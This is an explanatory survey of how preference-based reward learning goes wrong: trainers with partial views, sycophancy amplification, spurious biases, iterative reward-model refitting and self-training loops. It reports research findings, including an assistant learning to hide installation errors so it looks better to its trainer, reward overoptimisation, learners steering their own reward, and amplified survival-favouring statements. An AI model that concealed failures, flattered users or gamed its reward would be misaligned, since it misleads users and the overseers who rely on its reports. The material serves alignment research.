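Asking a trainer to compare the learner's answers avoids some of these problems, but it brings the trainer's blind spots into the recovered reward. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and gave feedback on how well it grasped a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

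A comparison can also mislead even when the trainer sees everything and picks the better answer, because it doesn't record why that answer was better. If the learner's good answers share an irrelevant habit, the reward model may learn to reward the habit.

### Judging from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when a trainer sees only some of what the learner did. The trainer gets an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$ about which trajectory $\xi$ produced it. If $G(\xi)$ is the true return of a trajectory, the trainer values the observation at its average return under that belief, and these averages take the place of rewards in the Bradley-Terry model:

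$$\bar G(o) = \sum_{\xi} B(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi)$$

Standard preference learning treats $\bar G$ as the true return. If each trajectory always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, the recovered reward gives every trajectory the value the trainer believes it has, so training favours whatever looks best to the trainer. The same is true of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the learner on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

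These mistakes would cancel out on average if the trainer knew the learner's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its environment. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, and it is even less likely in a loop, where the policy changes every round.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and the trainer considers a hidden failure 1 point worse than an open one. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time.

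If the assistant reports errors openly, it earns 11 points half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 3.5. If it suppresses them, a failure earns −5 and the average falls to 3, so reporting errors is better. But the log after a hidden failure contains only the driver's confirmation, as it would if the assistant had stopped after the driver, which earns 1 point. A trainer who thinks the two explanations equally likely values this log at −2, the average of −5 and 1. Suppressing errors then appears to earn 11 half the time and −2 the other half, an average of 4.5, and training on the recovered reward teaches the assistant to hide its failures.

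A more suspicious trainer would prevent this, because hiding a failure has no advantage once the trainer thinks a silent log is more than five-sixths likely to conceal one. But suspicion can cause a different mistake. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the trainer is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the trainer values the resulting log at −4.4. An open attempt is worth only −2.5 on average, yet it looks better to the trainer. The assistant therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping early looks like hiding a failure.

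Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, in which the learner looks better to the trainer than the truly best policy does, and the trainer overestimates it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the learner gives up true return so that the trainer underestimates it less. They prove that if each trajectory has a fixed observation and none of the truly best policies look best to the trainer, any policy that does look best must show at least one of these faults. In simulations of the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the theory predicted.

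### When the true return can still be recovered

An observer who knows what the trainer believes can sometimes correct the mistake. In a second example, the assistant installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical library. Success adds 5 points and failure subtracts 1. This time the log records failures but not successes, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as stopping after Python.

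If the trainer sees such a log and is 90 per cent sure that NumPy is there, the trainer values the log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. Standard preference learning assigns 5.5 points to both explanations, so the assistant learns to stop after Python and let the trainer assume that NumPy is there too.

The observer can separate the two values with other comparisons. If doing nothing is worth 0, the trainer's choices show that a failed attempt at NumPy without Python is worth −1, so failure subtracts 1 point. They also show that Python followed by a failed attempt is worth 0, so Python alone must be worth 1. The value of success is therefore (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6.

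No such calculation works for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and nothing else the trainer sees distinguishes the two cases. One can therefore infer only a weighted average of the two cases' values from the trainer's choices. If the trainer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant suppressed errors, adding 40 points to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 10 from the reward for success without it would leave those choices unchanged. No number of further comparisons would rule out this altered reward, and training on it would teach the assistant to suppress errors.

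In general, a return function $\tilde G$ fits all the trainer's choices exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \text{where } \sum_\xi B(\xi \mid o)\,G'(\xi) = 0 \text{ for every observation } o$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $G'$ must be the return of some reward function on states. If the only such $G'$ is zero, the trainer's choices determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, only other evidence can reduce the ambiguity. Unlike reward shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

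Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four small simulated cases, two for each example. Standard preference learning never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the trainer's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the reward was still ambiguous according to the theory, and they attributed the success to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered return. When there is ambiguity, however, some of the rewards that fit the feedback can lead to worse policies than ignoring the trainer's limits would.

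Finding out what the trainer believes is harder. Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore suppose that people judge behaviour by a limited set of features and believe each to be present to some degree. In the robot hand example, an observer who knew that the trainer thought the hand had grasped the ball could attribute the approval to grasping. This approach also covers a trainer who sees everything but can't assess it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof they can't follow.

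Suppose, in the feature model, that a trainer of the pay assistant cares about correct totals and tidy layout, but assumes that every tidy answer is correct and every untidy one wrong. If the trainer scores tidy answers 3 points higher, the observer can't tell whether correctness is worth 2 points and tidiness 1, or correctness nothing and tidiness 3. The observer also needs answers for which the trainer's beliefs about the two features differ, such as an untidy answer that the trainer has checked and found correct. Lang and Forré prove that the observer can recover the true return if the trainer's beliefs vary enough to linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

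They also show that the assumed model needn't match the trainer's beliefs exactly, as long as it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, but don't test this.

### Better, but for what reason?

Now suppose the trainer checks the pay assistant's arithmetic carefully and prefers $460 to $510 nine times in ten. The assistant also recommends a particular payroll program whenever it gets the sum right, and only then. The fitted reward gap between the two kinds of answer is still 2.2, but we can't tell from the comparisons how much of it comes from the total and how much from the recommendation.

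If the reward model splits the credit equally, the recommendation adds 1.1 points by itself. Training with $\beta = 1$ then triples the odds of a recommendation among answers with the same total. The trainer could correct this by comparing a right answer without the recommendation with a wrong answer with it, but this learner writes neither kind of answer.

Even a perfect reward model can make the habit more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how KL-regularised training changes the frequency of any trait. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it. In the notation used so far, the change is

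$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

A trait spreads if it tends to appear in highly rewarded answers, whether or not it causes the reward. A similar result holds for best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

For example, suppose the assistant gives the right total 40 per cent of the time, and recommends the program in 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, or 44 per cent of answers overall. A reward of 1 point for a right total and nothing for the recommendation raises right answers to 64 per cent and recommendations to 59 per cent. If the reward model mistakenly gives the recommendation 1 point as well, recommendations rise to 79 per cent instead.

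Further training can't push recommendations above 80 per cent, their share among right answers, if the reward is correct, but they can approach 100 per cent if it is mistaken.

### An experiment with a built-in correlation

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The main bias was a harmless tendency to put the word "AI" into answers where it didn't belong. They deliberately built a correlation between this bias and answer quality into the starting model, so the experiment shows the effect of such a correlation but doesn't measure how often one arises.

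GPT-4.1 acted as the trainer and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then paired the best answer with the worst. Only the preferred answer was biased in 41.2 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected answer was biased in 0.12 per cent. When 20 people judged answers to 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.1 and 1.3 per cent, so the result didn't depend on using a model as the trainer.

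When the trainer, GPT-4.1, compared two answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword 79 per cent of the time. But the reward model trained on its judgements gave the higher score to the answer with the keyword in 77 per cent of similar pairs. The bias towards the keyword came from the learner's own pattern of answers.

Reinforcement learning then raised the share of biased answers from 0.19 to 1.00, and DPO also raised it to 1.00. Selecting the best of 16 answers raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. Answer quality, as measured by GPT-4.1, also improved, so an engineer who tracked only overall quality would have seen a successful run. Best-of-16 selection also increased nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

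Hahm and colleagues then replaced the reward model with four public ones that had not been trained on the learner's answers. These models scored the answer without the keyword higher in about 70 to 87 per cent of matched pairs. Best-of-$N$ selection still increased the bias, because the learner's biased answers really were better. This matches the payroll example with the correct reward.

Varying the correlation between bias and quality gave the clearest evidence of the cause. Best-of-16 selection raised the share of biased answers from 11 to 33 per cent when they were only slightly better than the others, but the bias didn't grow when the two kinds of answer were about equally good. A comparison records only which answer is preferred, so even a small advantage in quality can produce a lopsided set of preferences.

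A biased reward model can also pass its bias to a learner that never had the correlation. The researchers used reward models fitted to the biased comparisons to train two other models, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters. The bias rose from 11 to 15 per cent in one and from 10 to 21 per cent in the other, measured when each model's answers were at their best. In another test, where biased pairs made up only 5 per cent of an otherwise ordinary set of human preferences, best-of-$N$ selection increased the bias about as much as it did with fully biased data.

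### Five rounds of fresh labels

Hahm and colleagues examined whether repeated labelling would correct a biased reward. Reward models can go wrong in other ways as engineers refit them to a changing policy, but they looked only at the bias. After each round, they took the best-performing model, had it answer 2,560 new prompts, and asked GPT-4.1 to rank the answers. They added the new pairs to the old ones, fitted a new reward model, and restarted training from the original learner.

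The bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth and was much weaker in the fifth, but quality also improved more slowly in the fifth. The composition of the pairs helps explain why.

| Share of preference pairs (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer is biased | 41.2 | 28.5 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 16.9 |
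| Only the rejected answer is biased | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Both are biased | 3.1 | 34.4 | 49.7 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| Neither is biased | 55.6 | 37.0 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 18.6 |

By the second round, the trained models put the keyword into nearly every answer. Most of the new pairs therefore contained two biased answers, so comparing them could not show whether the bias was good or bad. Among the pairs that differed in bias, the biased answer still won more than 99 per cent of the time in every round. More labels of the same kind diluted the misleading evidence, which lowered the reward model's confidence that the keyword was good, but they provided almost no evidence that the keyword was bad.

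Three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features did no better at separating bias from quality. With one, the bias again rose to 1.00. With the other two, it peaked at 0.59 and 0.67, but the trained learners beat the starting model in only 64 and 70 per cent of comparisons, against more than 90 per cent for the learner trained with the first. An algorithm that discounts one feature is likely to discount any other that nearly always occurs with it in the data.

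### How common are such correlations?

Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces this pattern without anyone building it in. There is better evidence that ordinary reward models favour irrelevant or harmful traits. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such traits: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one trait at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and compared the judgements of people and models.

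Across all five traits, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39 per cent of pairs. The traits correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward model tended to favour traits that people mildly disliked.

The data used to train four of these reward models offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent for jargon. The preference for lists was mostly genuine, since people also liked them in the controlled pairs. Jargon is closer to the payroll recommendation. It had only a slight advantage in the training data, where it was mixed with other qualities, but the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that isolated it. Because this data came from a mixture of sources rather than one learner's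 latest answers, it shows that reward models pick up such correlations but not that a learner's own outputs supply them.

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement, is the trait most directly linked to training. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers that agreed received the higher average reward. Best-of-$N$ selection made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as their theory predicts.

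One account traces the problem to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds of trainers choosing it, not on how many comparisons it wins. Suppose trainers favour agreement 60 per cent of the time in each of nine such pairs, but only 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds are about −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction even though agreement wins in nine of the ten pairs.

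Trainers may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers. For example, someone who already believes Eliza should get $510 will tend to mark $460 as wrong.

Both groups propose remedies that start by identifying the unwanted trait. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from increasing it, but applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated trait. This reduced overall disagreement with human judges from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement fell sharply for vagueness and jargon but rose slightly for lists and sycophancy. Such pairs supply a contrast that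 the learner's own answers may lack, but they are external evidence, and someone has to know which contrast to add.

Trainers can easily miss a trait that their reward favours, as happened in a deployed product. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, where a reward meant to identify good answers also favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

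OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

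## Retraining the reward model on the learner's latest outputs

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating both the preference data and the reward model. One reason is that a reward model becomes less reliable as the learner's answers move away from those in its training data. Refitting the reward model to on-policy data addresses that problem, but it also lets the learner's behaviour influence the next reward model.

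### Why a fixed reward model stops working

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, under a fixed reward model, true quality often improves at first and then falls while the learner's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation and usually study it by replacing the trainer with a much larger "gold" reward model. The gold model supplies all the labels, so its scores count as the true quality, and researchers can see when that quality starts to fall.

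Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to reward models that are too simple to represent the trainer's preferences exactly. Suppose the pay assistant's answers get 1 point better with each line of working up to five lines, and 1 point worse with each line after that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per line. Fitted to answers of one to five lines, it correctly adds 1 point per line. Training then makes the answers longer, and among answers of five to nine lines the reward model ranks every pair the wrong way round. More labels on the original answers wouldn't help, because the reward model already fits them perfectly.

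The obvious remedy is to label some of the new answers. Ackermann and colleagues avoid that expense by reusing the old labels and giving more weight to pairs that the current learner would be likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the original policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, a pair of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2 \mid x)}$$

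This method outperformed standard preference training on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, but it depends on the old data containing enough answers of the new kind. If a style of answer has gone from 1 per cent of the assistant's output to 50 per cent, only one old pair in 10,000 has both answers in that style, and each such pair gets a weight of 2,500, so the fit depends on very few labels.

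### How refitting can fail with correct labels

Retraining on new labels, even correct ones, doesn't fix a reward model that can only fit a straight line to answer length. If developers refit it to answers of five to nine lines, it subtracts 1 point per line, and a large enough update makes the answers too short again. If they pool answers of every length from one to nine lines, the best fit is flat and the learner gets no guidance on length. The model can't fit the whole range, so the outcome depends on which answers the learner has written.

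Something similar can happen without a separate reward model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the answers the learner samples. Suppose the trainer prefers style A to both B and C 51 per cent of the time, and B to C 99 per cent of the time. If the learner writes all three equally often, B scores 66 per cent and A only 51, although A beats both alternatives. If the learner stops writing C, A scores higher than B.

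Chen and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of retraining can make the policy oscillate when preferences form a cycle, and can make it collapse onto a few answers when preferences have a clear and consistent order. Both results require large updates and data that comes mostly from the current learner, and they also identify gentler settings that guarantee stability. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this method ranks the answers correctly however the learner samples them.

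### The learner as leader, the reward model as follower

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, describe repeated refitting as a game between a leader and a follower. The learner is the leader and sets its policy parameters $\theta$. The reward model is the follower, and its parameters become $\phi^*(\theta)$, the values that best fit the labels on that policy's outputs. The leader's full problem takes this response into account:

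$$\max_\theta\; F(\theta) = J\left(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\right), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi)$$

Here $J$ is the usual objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the reward model's average error on the learner's outputs. A change in $\theta$ affects $F$ in two ways, so the gradient splits into two terms:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{standard term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}$$

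The standard term treats the reward model as fixed, as ordinary algorithms do. The steering term measures how the learner's new outputs would change the next reward model, and how that would change the learner's score.

To calculate the steering term, Gauthier and colleagues use the influence function, a tool from statistics. Suppose the training data contained slightly more of one answer $y$. The influence function gives the direction and rate at which the fitted parameters of the reward model would move:

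$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

The gradient of $\ell$ shows how the parameters affect the error on that answer. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total error, and reflects how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. Gauthier and colleagues prove that following the full gradient is the same as ordinary training on an "effective reward":

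$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \left\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal{I}(x,y)\right\rangle$$

where $\bar g$ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the learner's average score fastest. An answer earns a bonus if training on it would push the reward model in that direction, and a penalty if it would push the other way.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model has only one parameter, a weight $w$ that it multiplies by the number of lines in an answer. The trainer scores each answer instead of comparing pairs. Half the assistant's answers have one line, half have three, and all of them are really worth 1 point. The least-squares weight is 0.4.

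| Lines | True value | Reward model's score | Steering adjustment | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.24 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.20 | −0.24 | 0.96 |

The reward model overrates three-line answers, so adding more of them to the data would lower $w$ and therefore the score of every answer. The effective reward includes this drop, which reduces the false advantage of long answers from 0.80 to 0.32.

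Standard training drops the steering term and pursues the full 0.80. This can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, in which the learner keeps exploiting errors in the reward model and never reaches the solution of the full game. They write that retraining reinforces the errors. In their step-by-step account, however, refitting corrects the reward model's overestimates for the learner's current answers, but by then the learner is already moving towards answers on which the reward model hasn't been corrected.

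### A reward model that is right where the learner stands

The simplest demonstration is a simulation in which the learner's action is a list of 50 numbers. Only the first three are useful, and true utility peaks at 10 when each of them is 2 and the other 47 are zero. The reward model is a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so it can't represent a peak. Its weights start at about 1 for the three useful numbers and at small random values for the others. In each of 300 rounds, the learner takes one step, and the reward model takes one step towards predicting the true utility of the learner's latest action. Under standard training, the learner puts more and more into the 47 useless numbers, and true utility rises and then falls.

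Gauthier and colleagues also analyse an idealised version in which the learner jumps straight to its best response in each round. They prove that the action then stays on the straight line defined by the reward model's starting weights and settles beyond the best point on that line. With the simulation's constants and typical starting weights, the best point on the line has a utility of about 6, while the point where the learner settles has a utility of about 4.

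At that final point, the reward model predicts the utility of the learner's action almost exactly, so further correct labels on that action would change almost nothing. Each label indicates how good the current action is, but not which direction to change it in to improve it.

In their next simulation, Gauthier and colleagues used a less restricted reward model, a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. It had to learn a peak in ten dimensions from the learner's 50 most recent actions. The standard learner again improved and then drifted away from the peak. Two changes each prevented most of the damage without altering the learner's objective. With layers of 256 units, the collapse largely disappeared. The small network also came close to the peak if it kept training on every action since the start, 20,000 by the end. Keeping the last 500 was not reliably better than keeping just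 one.

### The correction and what it needs to know

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the steering term back, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$, and call the method foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). The exact term requires inverting $H$, which is impractical for a large network. Their "relaxed" version replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and considers only how training on an answer changes that answer's own score. With $U$ as the true utility, the correction becomes

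$$-\left(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\right)\left\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\right\|^2$$

Retraining penalises answers that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates. In both simulations, this correction brought the learner close to the peak.

However, the relaxed version gives the learner information that the standard one lacks, because the learner's objective includes the true utility, even for actions the trainer hasn't yet labelled. At the ideal action in the 50-number simulation, the corrected objective gives the true utility a weight of 1.2 and the reward model's score a weight of −0.2. A learner with such direct access to the true utility has little need for a reward model, so the simulation is weak evidence for the value of foresight itself.

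A "lookahead" version removes this advantage. It estimates the correction from the change in an answer's score between the last two reward models:

$$r_{\phi_t}(x,y) - r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x,y)$$

If the latest retraining lowered the reward model's scores for long answers, the model had probably overrated them, so the learner should be cautious about giving long answers. The trainer still labels data for the reward model but doesn't have to judge each answer the learner considers.

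One experiment tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the learner wrote eight short answers and trained on the one with the best score, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the original model acted as the trainer. It compared the chosen answer with one of its own, and the comparison went into the reward model's training data. A larger model then judged the resulting learners on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

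| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

The relaxed version has a clear lead, but it used the trainer's judgements of all eight candidates, whereas standard training used a judgement of only the chosen one. The lookahead result is a fairer test of foresight, and it is much weaker. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029, so a two-sided test would put it just above the usual 0.05 threshold. All training used a single random seed.

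It is also unclear whether standard training collapsed here, because Gauthier and colleagues don't compare any of the three learners with the model it started from. The trainer's preferences came from a frozen model, which rated an answer by how predictable the words were to it, not by whether the answer was true. Some of the relaxed learner's wins may reflect caution rather than better knowledge, since it sometimes declined to answer questions, including an easy one about the United Arab Emirates, and the judge had instructions to punish confident falsehoods.

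### Do the assumptions hold?

The derivation assumes that the reward model's error is strongly convex in its parameters, which means it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Gauthier and colleagues checked this in the simulation with the small network. The assumption failed at all 81 points they examined, because the error curved downwards in at least one direction at each point. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one calculated with the inverse of $H$, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical directions. That supports using the relaxed correction in this small case, but the theorem still doesn't apply, because the inverse of $H$ no longer describes how a unique best fit would move.

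In the Llama experiment, only the reward model's final layer was trained. The error is convex in that layer's weights, so this part of the theory fits better. But a reward model with a single trainable layer is very limited, and limited reward models were the ones that failed in the simulations.

Another assumption is that the reward model and the learner train on separate timescales, with the reward model training almost to completion between updates to the learner. The experiments didn't follow this schedule. In the 50-number simulation, both took one step per round, and in the small-network simulation, the learner took 15 steps before each refit of the reward model. The Llama learner and its reward model both updated after every four prompts. The results may therefore be partly due to the reward model lagging behind the learner, which is a different problem from the missing steering term.

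A far-sighted learner also has a reason to influence its own reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, warn that an agent that learns its reward while optimising it may deliberately steer the learning towards an easier reward. They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent cannot do this. In the simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, correct labels limit the danger, because an overrated answer loses its advantage once the trainer has scored it. If the trainer made a consistent mistake, the labels would increase the danger instead. For example, if the trainer takes a larger total as a good sign and the reward model hasn't fully learned that mistake, the relaxed correction favours 510 even more strongly than the reward model does.

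### When refitting helps

In other experiments, repeated refitting worked well without any steering term. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of preference training on a 410-million-parameter learner. In each round, the current learner answered 1,000 instructions and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the answers. They then fitted a new 70-million-parameter reward model and trained the learner against it with only a very light KL penalty.

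The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the learner reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. With a fresh start each round, the fourth-round learners still had positive gold scores at that distance, however Wolf and colleagues combined the data. The gains were small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

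Wolf and colleagues varied what they carried over from earlier rounds.

| Choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling was clearly best, and the sample was slightly better than the latest round alone |
| Reward model | The latest one, or a combination of all of them | Combining made little difference at 70 million parameters, but some combinations nearly matched pooled data at 160 million |
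| Starting policy | The original learner, the latest learner, or a point between the two | The original was the most reliable |

Pooling gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the latest round alone. Training on the fixed-size sample, which covered the same rounds without the extra data, worked only slightly better than training on the latest round, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the extra data rather than from keeping old answers in the training set.

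The starting policy mattered most when the learner had already overoptimised. Learners that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in rounds three and four. Learners that restarted from the original learner, using the same method of sampling data, improved every round. Starting from a point between the original and latest learners gave steady average gains but did not rescue the worst runs. These results match the arithmetic of the two-answer loop, in which a continuing learner carries its old errors into the next round. However, restarting also discards what the learner gained in the previous round.

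These findings are compatible with those of Gauthier and colleagues, whose simulated learners never started afresh. In their simulations, collapse was worst when the reward model was small and forgot old data. Wolf and colleagues got better results by changing those conditions, and also with larger reward models.

The good results depend on a trainer whose labels are correct by definition. In the early rounds of Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the keyword bias spread despite pooled labels and fresh starts.

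Wolf and colleagues also consider whether repeated rounds of retraining would converge. They call a reward model stable if training a learner on it, and then refitting it to that learner's answers, returns the same reward model. Existing theory guarantees steady convergence to such a point if the reward model's error is smooth and strongly convex, and if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the learner's answers. They point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks the last condition, because a slight change in reward can produce a very different policy. Even convergence wouldn't guarantee a good learner, since the 50-number example has a stable reward model that is accurate on the learner's current answers, while the learner gets less than half the possible utility.

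### Refitting without new labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, go further and have the reward model itself label the learner's answers. Their method, SAVE, gives the reward model an extra output that estimates the average score of the learner's answers to each prompt. The learner writes 16 answers to a prompt, and SAVE trains the reward model to raise the scores of those above the average and lower the scores of those below it. Early in training, SAVE ignores answers that score close to the average. The learner then trains on the updated reward, and the process repeats with its next answers.

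The starting reward model had an average accuracy of 76.0 per cent on six standard tests. SAVE raised this to 76.7 with one learner and 77.3 with another, while training for longer on existing preference data raised it to 76.4. Wang and colleagues then used the better SAVE reward model to train a new learner, which won 54.2 per cent of comparisons with a strong reference model after an adjustment for length. A learner trained with the original reward model won 51.7 per cent.

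The improvements in accuracy are small. With the weaker learner, changing the learning rate alone moved the average by 0.3 points, and the settings that produced 76.7 per cent were the best of those tried on the same tests. Freezing the learner reduced the final accuracy to 76.4 and 76.5 per cent, so up-to-date answers accounted for only part of the gain.

The results also depended heavily on the details of the method. When Wang and colleagues replaced the learned estimate of the average with the mean score of each batch of answers, accuracy fell to about 69 per cent. When they instead trained on only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, it stayed at about 76 per cent. In one case, that variant ranked one of two equally correct answers above the other, which taught the reward model to separate them by their wording.

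SAVE's external evidence about the trainer's wishes comes from the preference pairs that its starting reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, learned from before the loop began. The loop adds no new information about those wishes. Each update raises scores that are already above the average for a prompt and lowers those below it. Suppose the reward model gives the wrong total, 510, a score of 3 and the right total, 460, a score of 1. If the assistant writes 510 in 60 per cent of its answers and 460 in the rest, the average is 2.2, so SAVE raises the score of 510 and lowers that of 460. With the settings in the paper, the early filter would hold this prompt back for only about the first 40 of 320 steps.

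The improvement must therefore come from generalisation. If the reward model is right about most answers, strengthening those judgements can also correct some of its wrong ones, because the same network produces them all. That is plausible for a model that starts at 76 per cent, and Wang and colleagues also protect its existing knowledge with a very low learning rate of one ten-millionth. They don't test a reward model that starts out mostly wrong about some kind of answer.

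Their theory doesn't settle the question either. It shows that training the learner also produces useful examples for the reward model, but it assumes that the reward model's training loss rises as its scores move further from the true reward. SAVE calculates that loss from the reward model's own scores, so the loss can be low when the reward model is confidently wrong. For example, on the question about Eliza's pay, the loss falls as the reward model's confidence in 510 increases.

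## Training on one's own selected answers

Unlike SAVE, expert iteration doesn't need a reward model to score the learner's answers. The learner writes several answers to each question, a check discards the ones that fail, and the learner trains on the rest as if an expert had written them. The retrained learner then writes the next batch. If the pay assistant answers Eliza's question ten times, giving 460 four times and 510 six times, a check against the known total of 460 keeps the four correct answers and discards the other six.

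Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give practical reasons for training models this way: expert-written examples are expensive, and human feedback may become less informative as models approach human ability. Their definition of self-improvement allows outside checkers, as long as the loop runs without people once it has started.

The method comes from game-playing programs. In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber trained a network to play the board game Hex. A tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, used the network's suggestions to find better moves than the network could pick alone. The network then learned to imitate the search, and this made the next search stronger. In language models, a check on the answer replaces the search. In STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, then trained it on the solutions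 that ended in the right answer. ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues, later applied much the same cycle to larger models on mathematics and programming problems.

In an exact version of one round, the new policy is the old one restricted to accepted answers:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,V(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,V(x,y')}$$

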